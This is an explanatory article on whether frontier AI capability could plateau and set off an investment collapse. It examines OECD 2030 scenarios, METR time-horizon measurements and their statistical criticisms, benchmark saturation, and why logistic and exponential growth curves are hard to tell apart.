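# Whether AI capability gains could level off, and the collapse that might follow

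## What a plateau in AI would be

A plateau in artificial intelligence would be a period of a year or more in which the most capable systems stop getting better. AI has improved quickly for over a decade, and companies are spending on the assumption that it will keep improving. In January 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of the modern field, told the Guardian's Dan Milmo in *‘We could hit a wall’* that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning a difficulty that nobody foresees now and nobody solves quickly. Bengio thought continued progress more likely and called a stall "a minority scenario", but he said it could lead to a financial crash because many of the people putting trillions into AI expect advances to continue at about the current pace. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley put spending on data centres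 at $2.9 trillion by 2028.

The press commonly called investment that depends on continued AI progress a "house of cards". Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* described a fear that circular deals were propping up a "multi-trillion-dollar house of cards". In such a deal, the chipmaker Nvidia invests in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips. Futurism's *Uncharted Territory* applies the same image to AI companies whose customers have grown used to free versions. In the house-of-cards scenario, a stall in capability disappoints investors, funding collapses, and the lack of money then holds capability back further.

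### How a frontier model gets better

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It contains a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers (the parameters) that turn an input into an output. The model gets its skills from training instead of having them written by hand. Training software feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming and much else.

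The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26. Developers keep raising that number because of scaling laws, which describe how performance improves by a predictable amount as parameters, data and compute grow. The report says this relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. But it is a pattern in past data, and it predicts a technical score, so a model can follow the scaling law exactly and still disappoint the people paying for it.

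In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts tasks, often mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. This works best where answers are easy to check. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) judged that the gains seem to carry over to other kinds of task less well than the gains from pretraining do.

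Developers can also spend more computation after training. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses to work on a request, including the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI began deliberately scaling this up with its o1 models in 2024, and other developers followed. Because the same model does better on a hard problem if its user pays for more reasoning, anyone who claims that capability has stopped rising needs to specify the cost per answer.

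Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less training compute. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a result that took 800 chips in one year would take 100 of the same chips two years later. One invention, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), accounted for more than a tenth of the efficiency gains in that period. The rest came from many other improvements, which is some evidence that progress doesn't depend on rare breakthroughs.

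Someone also has to pay for the growth in training compute, which Bengio and colleagues put at about five times a year for the models that use the most. Chips give only about 30% more performance per dollar each year, so costs rise steeply. Hobbs and colleagues report that the cost of the compute behind frontier models rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. A frontier training run now costs roughly $500 million in compute alone, and estimates for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion.

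Capability gains depend partly on funding. Researchers may find a better method on a modest budget, but another fivefold increase in training compute would require raising more money. If investors pulled back, Bengio and colleagues expect that growth in compute would slow substantially and that further gains would depend more on algorithmic progress. That alone would mean slower improvement. Concluding that improvement would stop requires a further argument, which people who talk of a "wall" tend to leave out.

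### Slowdown, plateau, sudden halt and a test that tops out

People use "wall", "plateau" and "slowdown" more or less interchangeably, and they often mistake a maxed-out test for one of them. To see the differences, suppose there were a perfect measure of capability with no upper limit, and the best model's score had been rising by 20 points a year.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
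|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 100 | 120 | 140 | 150 | 158 | 164 |
| Plateau, after a slowdown | 100 | 120 | 135 | 142 | 143 | 143 |
| Sudden halt | 100 | 120 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Benchmark saturation: true capability | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |
| Benchmark saturation: marks on a 100-mark test | 60 | 82 | 95 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

In a slowdown, capability keeps rising, but more slowly than before. In the first row, yearly gains shrink from 20 points to 10, then 8, then 6, but the best model still improves every year. A plateau, or stall, means that frontier capability stays about the same for a year or more, as it does in the second row from year 3. A sudden halt is a plateau that begins within months and has no slowdown before it. The third row shows no sign of a slowdown through the end of year 2.

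A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing models. It saturates when scores reach the maximum, and after that it can't show whether models are still improving. The model in the last two rows improves by 20 points every year, but its marks rise only from 99 to 100 and then stay there. AI systems reached the maximum on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, at some point after 2023. Someone who followed only that test would have reported a plateau, but the best score on FrontierMath, a newer and much harder set of mathematics problems, rose from 2% in 2024 to 20% in 2025.

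Users' impressions can mislead in the same direction. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, many people were disappointed, and Landymore recalls that the launch revived talk of AI hitting a wall. In blind comparisons, users did not prefer it to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. But GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a set of competition mathematics questions, compared with GPT-4o's 42%, and 86% on expert-level science questions, compared with 70%. Some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted thought users hadn't noticed the improvement because most people do not ask chatbots competition mathematics questions. Such impressions are not evidence of a plateau, but they could still frighten investors.

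A plateau by definition has to last a year, so nobody can confirm one until a year after it starts. In the table, the slowdown and the plateau look much alike until year 4. Lenders and shareholders will not wait for confirmation, so a crash could follow a slowdown that people mistook for a plateau. A real plateau could also go unrecognised for months while companies kept building.

### The OECD's picture of a stalled 2030

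Hobbs and colleagues give the most detailed public description of what a plateau would look like. They set out four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible and don't assign probabilities to them. The scenarios are based on the research literature, interviews with nine experts and an extrapolation of past trends, with evidence up to October 2025.

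In the "progress stalls" scenario, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025, but are more polished and better integrated into other software. They handle text, speech, images and video. They know a great deal, can do some university-level mathematics, and quickly finish short, clearly specified tasks. They still make things up, and they lose track of longer or more complicated tasks, so people have to supply detailed instructions and context and then check the results. They do not really learn from experience, and their memory consists of keeping notes and taking in a lot of text at once. They can analyse a social situation in writing but cannot join smoothly in a conversation among several people. Robots running on them manage simple tasks in tightly controlled surroundings, or harder ones after extensive training for that specific setting.

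During a plateau, businesses would keep adopting AI systems and building products on them, so AI's effect on the economy could grow every year even though the models had stopped improving.

Hobbs and colleagues list several possible causes of a plateau. Bigger models and more reasoning training might stop producing gains. Developers might run into limits on compute or data, and might not find another invention on the scale of the transformer. Public caution could stall development, and so could government policy, whether on purpose or by accident. Investment could also fall sharply, in which case a loss of funding would cause the stall. Bengio warns of the reverse, in which a technical stall causes the crash. The house-of-cards scenario requires both causal links, one after the other.

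Hobbs and colleagues quantified the scenarios using a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time skilled people take to do the task. For software tasks, they started from a time horizon of 137 minutes in 2025, doubling every seven months.

| Scenario | What happens to the time horizon | Software task in mid-2030, at 50% success | Historical parallel |
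|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | It doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | Airliner speeds, level at about 500 knots after 1960 |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | It doubles every 7 months | 24 days | Moore's law in computer chips |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | The cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

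Days in the table are 24 hours long, so two days means 48 hours of human work. In the "slows" row, the waits between doublings are 7 months, then 9.1, then 11.8, and so on. The waits keep lengthening, but another doubling always comes, so this kind of slowdown never becomes a plateau. In the "accelerates" row, the waits shrink so fast that the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 70 months, and no real quantity grows that way. Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating at tasks of one month and call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary.

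The scenarios also differ in how much people still have to do. If progress slows, AI systems are useful assistants that can do well-specified jobs that take hours or days, but people still define the work and review the important decisions. If progress continues, systems can carry out many entirely digital professional projects that take months, while people set the direction and limits. If progress accelerates, systems match or surpass people at most or all mental work and can revise their own plans to pursue broad goals, though robots still lag somewhat behind.

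A plateau could also be uneven. Reinforcement learning might keep making systems better at mathematics and coding while hardly anything else improves. Whether that should count as a plateau depends on what people wanted from AI. It might satisfy investors who had invested in software tools, but would disappoint those who had expected AI to replace office workers.

Hobbs and colleagues have reservations about their own stall scenario. Given the past record, they say, some useful new methods will probably appear by 2030, and larger models and more reasoning training should bring at least incremental gains, even if they fall short of hopes. These are good reasons to doubt a complete standstill, but they do much less to rule out a slowdown. When asked what they expected for 2030, the experts described performance in line with "slows" and "continues".

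The OECD's baseline is already out of date. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR, whose measurements supplied the OECD's starting figures, published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports its finding that frontier models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or some 40 hours. That is ten times the 4 hours in the stalled scenario for 2030 and close to the 48 hours in the "slows" scenario, with more than three years to go. METR has since added longer tasks to its test, so the comparison is rough, but a tenfold gap leaves plenty of room for error. The models still fall short of people on open-ended work that calls for judgement, and the stalled scenario's description of human checking holds up better there.

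AI capabilities did not plateau at their 2025 level, but they could still plateau at their 2027 level. Hobbs and colleagues explicitly allow for rapid progress up to 2027 followed by a levelling-off.

Bengio and colleagues included a condensed version of the OECD's four scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 experts that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit. They concluded that anything from stagnation to better-than-human performance was plausible by 2030. This is weaker corroboration than it looks, because the two teams worked together on the scenarios and Bengio was among the nine experts the OECD interviewed. The press warning, the OECD paper and the safety report therefore partly reflect one person's judgement.

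None of these sources settles whether capability can stall, given how many separate things drive it, or whether a stall would bring down the industry. Two people in Milmo's article disagree on the second question. David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, had written that only human-level AI could justify the spending proposed for the coming decade. If he is right, even a slowdown might cause a crash. The technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks the tools could transform advertising, search and software without reaching human level, in which case the industry could outlast a plateau.

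## What the measurements show in late 2026

If frontier models had stopped improving, charts that compare models across several years should have flattened. METR's time-horizon chart, the best known of these, was still climbing steeply in November 2026. How much that proves depends on METR's methods, and critics have found real weaknesses in them.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because single benchmarks saturate quickly and scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable. They chose human working time as the unit so that it would work for both a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2025.

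The test set contains 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps in a programmer's day that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours and cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. One of them, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. A computer program marks every attempt.

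Professionals with about five years' experience on average then did the tasks against the clock, in more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary one. Models attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

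log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the task's length in minutes and p is the model's chance of success. The fit gives each model its own α, which is higher for a more capable model, and its own β, which is higher if its chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is the length at which α = β × log₂(t), or t = 2^(α/β).

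Take an invented model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6. Its horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes.

| Task length for a person | log₂(t) | α − β × log₂(t) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 8 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 10 | −2.4 | 8% |

The same curve crosses 80% at about 13 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is close to the ratio Kwa and colleagues found for real models. A doubling of the horizon is a fairly modest improvement on any one task. If a successor has α = 4.2 and the same β, the horizon doubles to 128 minutes, but the chance of finishing a 64-minute task rises only from 50% to 65%.

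A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of such tasks overall, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

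### From seven months to under four

In March 2025 the leading models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they thought the pace might have increased in 2024. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, combined the new results with the old ones for the earliest models, and got the same long-run doubling time of 196 days (METR, 2026).

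The recent pace is much faster. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months from the update of 20 November 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that can finish a week's work. As a rough check, the horizon grew from 50 minutes in March 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026, which is between five and six doublings in 20 months, or one about every 3.6 months. At the old rate it would have reached only about 6 hours.

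A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. Extrapolating their trend, Kwa and colleagues projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the recent rate held, models would reach it by mid-2027.

In the update, Kinniment and colleagues had to add longer and more open-ended tasks to the test because the old ones had become too easy for the best models. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR judged it roughly on trend, relying partly on information from Anthropic.

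By November, METR (2026) was calling Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. Much of the evidence came from a restricted version of a public contest in training a small language model quickly. That evidence doesn't depend on estimates of how long tasks take people, so it usefully supports the time-horizon chart. However, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit METR's summary before publication.

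### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

Another way to follow progress over many years is to combine existing tests, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, does in its Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a test can rank only the models that score in its middle range. Models pass through that range so quickly that no single test shows a long trend.

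They estimate a difficulty for every test and an ability for every model at the same time. Suppose a 2022 model took only an easy test, a 2026 model took only a hard one, and a 2024 model took both. The 2024 model's two scores show how much harder the second test is, so the other two models can be placed on one scale even though they have no test in common. With dozens of tests and many models that took more than one, these comparisons become fairly reliable.

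The index is broader than METR's set of tasks, but its units have no everyday meaning, so converting a ten-point gain into hours of work requires a further assumption. One of the main criticisms of the time-horizon chart, discussed below, relies on such a conversion.

Epoch AI also looked for a change of pace across several measures around the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and found that progress had sped up on three of them. All three draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. The pace did not visibly change on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools, but the results covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The acceleration since 2024 is well supported for work whose results can be checked,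 but it may not extend much beyond that.

### Tests that run out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI designed to be very hard for AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Later models can gain at most 2.4 points, so Tier 4 scores will look flat from now on.

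ARC-AGI-3 was also saturated, even faster but less completely. It is a set of small interactive environments whose rules a player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's verified results, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Whether ARC-AGI-3 still has room to measure gains therefore depends on the software around the model, and a chart that mixed the two setups could show a jump or a stall where the models had barely changed.

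| Test | Best score at launch | Latest score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (November 2026) | 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | No comparable score | 100% (November 2026) | – |

A time horizon has no maximum, so when a model solves almost every task, its estimate becomes very uncertain instead of stopping at a top score. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, described this in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January she had guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old tasks.

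The upper end of that interval is more than 12 times its lower end. That is a difference of more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent pace, so a year-long plateau could have gone undetected. The longer tasks in the November update should narrow the interval, but they will also become too short to measure models that improve tenfold in a year.

### The case that the charts overstate progress

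In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the day after METR's update, Ramez Naam (2026) challenged the charts by comparing them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. He used the 80% success level and matched models as far as possible. The charts implied a horizon 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the implied horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that the AI systems inside these companies could reliably do jobs of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

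OpenAI's own findings were mixed. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, measured how the company's researchers used coding agents, which are models that write and run programs over many steps. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

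Naam is right that real work is messier than METR's tasks, and METR agrees. The factor of 133 is much less well supported. The long horizons in the comparison come from converting Capabilities Index scores into hours, not from METR measurements, so any error in the conversion also affects the ratio. Critics raised this objection with Naam. They also suggested that Anthropic, which had published no comparable data, might be well ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks in the company data were impossible.

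Impossible tasks would greatly shorten a model's measured 80% horizon. If 15% of the requests in a company's records were too vague or too broken for anyone to complete, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. There is some sign of this in the company figures. On METR's tasks, a model's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon. Inside OpenAI, the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes by Naam's figures, yet the agents finish nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, roughly 15 times as long. Success there falls slowly with length, so many short jobs must fail for reasons unrelated to how long they take. At 50% success, the gap between METR's chart and OpenAI's experience is closer to 15 to 1 than to 133 to 1.

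Some of the remaining gap may depend on whose working time is used to measure a task's length. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on real changes to METR's own software, they found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's task lengths are times for its own experienced researchers, an hour on its measure could correspond to most of a day on METR's chart. That could account for the whole difference at 50%. Even so, OpenAI's shorter times would be the relevant ones for a company that wanted to replace its experienced researchers.

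Whether the gap is growing matters more to the question of a plateau than how large it is. Naam says it is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the charts would predict. This is the most important part of the criticism because, if it holds up, the same gain on tests is bringing smaller gains at work, which is what customers pay for. But the internal horizon was still lengthening, and the evidence covers only four months at one company, during which researchers were also giving their agents harder jobs. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents succeeding more often while taking on increasingly complex tasks, including well-defined ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

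Statisticians have raised a separate problem with the scale itself. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly harder for the models than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

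This mainly weakens the part of the record covering models of the GPT-4 period, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth.

Their more serious warning is that nothing guarantees difficulty will keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than 30 hours. If tasks of 50 and 500 hours turned out to be about equally hard for AI, horizons would rise sharply while the models improved only slightly. If difficulty rose steeply somewhere in that range, horizons would stall there and the chart would show a plateau even though the models were still improving. If the line bends after 2026, readers will have to check whether the tasks caused it before attributing it to the models.

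The long tasks are also the least well measured. METR's January 2026 set had only 31 of them. METR had timed people on 5, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Because so few tasks determine the result at the top of the range, the trend also depends on the mix of tasks METR chooses.

The best answer to this worry is *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong from 29 November, which recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. If METR had misjudged those times by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all the task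 lengths by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

An error that grew with task length would make the estimated doubling time wrong. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are. Only METR has the data to test that. But such a bias would have to be enormous to turn growth of three to ten times a year into no growth. METR doesn't fit a levelling-off curve to its data because it sees no sign of growth slowing.

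### Work that no program can mark

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from tasks that a computer can score. Kwa and colleagues sorted their longer tasks into two groups by messiness, using 16 signs such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on the messier group, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no plateau on the messier one. This is only partly reassuring, because a program scored even the messy tasks, and when METR later had people judge the models' work as a whole, performance dropped substantially.

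Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks in the November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims for AI, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

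Models also show signs of improvement at designing tests. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it rated models "clearly below the bar". That seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, but the bar may be low, or a competent design may still be of no use to a specialist. A single rise in a verbal grade over one year can't show how fast models are improving, or whether the pace has halved.

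More of this evidence will arrive slowly, because each result needs an expert's time and the experts may disagree. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish. Studying a company from the inside might help, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

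By November 2026, frontier models had not plateaued on work that a program can score, and none of the known faults in the charts is large enough to have hidden a plateau over the previous two years. On work that depends on judgement, the evidence suggests that models have improved from a low level, but it is too limited to rule out a slowdown.

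## Telling a levelling curve from an exponential

Growth towards a ceiling looks like unlimited growth for much of its course. METR's time horizons were rising faster than ever in November 2026, but a curve that levels off in 2028 could pass through almost the same points.

### How late an S-curve shows

The usual model of growth with a limit is the logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S. It starts out exponential, slows as it nears the ceiling, and then flattens. Let E be the value that an exponential would have reached by a given date, and K the ceiling. The logistic value L is then

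L = E / (1 + E/K)

While E is tiny compared with K, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, so L almost equals E. When E reaches K, L is half of K. Monthly gains grow until that date, called the midpoint or inflection point, and shrink afterwards.

In this hypothetical example, the ceiling is 200 hours, about five working weeks. The best model is at 40 hours in November 2026, and the underlying exponential doubles every 3.6 months, the latest reported rate.

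| Date | Exponential (hours) | Logistic (hours) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 25 | 22 | 11% |
| November 2026 | 50 | 40 | 20% |
| March 2027 | 100 | 67 | 33% |
| June 2027 (midpoint) | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| October 2027 | 400 | 133 | 67% |
| February 2028 | 800 | 160 | 80% |

A logistic curve is 20% below the matching exponential two doublings before its midpoint and 50% below it at the midpoint, whatever the ceiling. Growth therefore slows gradually to a plateau. In this example, the horizon can rise by only another 25% after February 2028, so the plateau starts around then, but nobody could confirm it until early 2029.

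METR's error bars are larger than most of the gap between the two curves. METR (2026) reviewed them in March and found that they often span a factor of two in each direction, mainly because the result depends heavily on which tasks are in the set. A model at the midpoint of the levelling curve has half the horizon that the exponential predicts, which is at the edge of that range. The first reading in the table that falls clearly outside the range is in October 2027, when the best model is already two-thirds of the way to the ceiling.

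Choices in the analysis add to the uncertainty, especially for the newest models, which are the ones that would show a bend. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. When METR instead treated Opus 4.6 as having succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, because the better record on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper. Estimates differ even for OpenAI's o3, an older model. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread that collected METR's results, gives 92 minutes, while *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the conference version of METR's original paper, gives about 110 minutes. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between the two curves in November 2026.

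The trend across many models is a better test than any single reading. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161 days). At those limits, exponential growth would multiply the horizon by 4.8 to 10.6 in a year. The logistic in the table multiplies it by only 3.6 between November 2026 and November 2027, so analysts might suspect a slowdown by the end of that period, but probably not much sooner.

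### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

Rearranging the formula gives the ceiling that a measurement implies:

K = E × L / (E − L)

The denominator of this fraction is the difference between two uncertain, nearly equal numbers. Suppose the early trend predicts a 10-hour horizon for a new model.

| Measured horizon | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|
| 10 hours or more | None |
| 9.5 hours | 190 hours |
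| 9 hours | 90 hours |
| 8 hours | 40 hours |
| 5 hours | 10 hours |

An error of half an hour moves the estimated ceiling from 90 hours to 190, and an error of an hour removes it. With an error bar from 5 to 20 hours, the measurement provides almost no information about where the ceiling is.

One reason METR gives for not fitting a logistic to its chart is that, on data from the left side of the curve, small differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. The objection applies equally to fits that favour METR, such as the logistic Kwa and colleagues tried in 2025, which put the inflection point far in the future. That result is no more trustworthy than a fit that puts the inflection point in the past.

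### The case for a midpoint in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's own data on time horizons. They used the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the paper in February. From September 2024 onwards, the horizons rose roughly in a straight line, as a logistic curve does around its midpoint.

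Data alone can't settle which curve is right, so Ge and colleagues also proposed a mechanism. They treat a model's horizon as a product:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability that comes from pretraining and from later training that doesn't involve reasoning. "Reasoning" is the ability to work through a problem in writing before answering, and it is zero for models not trained to do this. Both components depend on the release date, and the two γ's set how much each contributes. If both follow logistic curves, base ability passed its midpoint on 21 November 2024, and reasoning would do so on 6 June 2026. In this model, base ability was already levelling off when reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept the total rising. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

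Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between a curve and the data. Its square root gives a typical error, which seems to be in minutes given the size of the numbers.

| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Horizons | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two logistic components | Success on tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
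| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two flexible components | Success on tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two exponential components | Success on tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

These scores don't show which shape fits best. The two-component exponential reduces to METR's simple exponential when the contribution of reasoning is set to almost nothing. In a fair comparison it could do no worse than METR's curve, yet its error is eight times as large, so much of the difference must come from the fitting methods. The single logistic also has an advantage, because it is the only curve in the table that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising the error used to score it. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to.

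The paper makes a modest claim and a stronger one. It says that it isn't meant as a rigorous forecast, that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that a plateau deserves equal consideration. But it also says that the data does not support exponential growth, and it concludes that the increase is "plateauing or possibly linear". The modest claim is well supported, because 15 data points are too few to rule out a plateau, but the stronger claim depends on the fit.

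### Testing the fit

A least-squares fit to raw minutes gives nearly all the weight to the handful of models from late 2024 and 2025, although the data cover the six years since 2019. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was 137. If a curve misses both by 10%, the errors are 24 seconds and nearly 14 minutes. The fit squares these errors, so GPT-5's counts more than a thousand times as much as GPT-4's.

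On a logarithmic scale, the two misses are equal, and growth around the supposed midpoint in June 2025 looks ordinary. The best horizon rose from 92 minutes to 137 in the 113 days between o3's release in April 2025 and GPT-5's in August. That is a doubling time of 197 days, almost the same as METR's long-run figure of 196.

But it was slow compared with the recent past. Using its task set at the time, METR had found that horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024. The pace had nearly halved from that, and a logistic curve at its midpoint would grow at exactly half its original rate. The lull that Ge and colleagues detected was real, but the time-horizon scale may be partly responsible for it. Even if models were improving steadily, horizons would rise quickly through the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, then appear to slow down.

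Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling progress exponential, or saying that it is hitting a wall, requires a measure on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. AI capability has no such measure. This undermines METR's exponential and the June 2025 midpoint equally, because stretching or squeezing the scale can turn an exponential into a levelling curve, or the reverse. A complete plateau is more robust, because if the best model stops improving, the line is flat on every scale that ranks models correctly.

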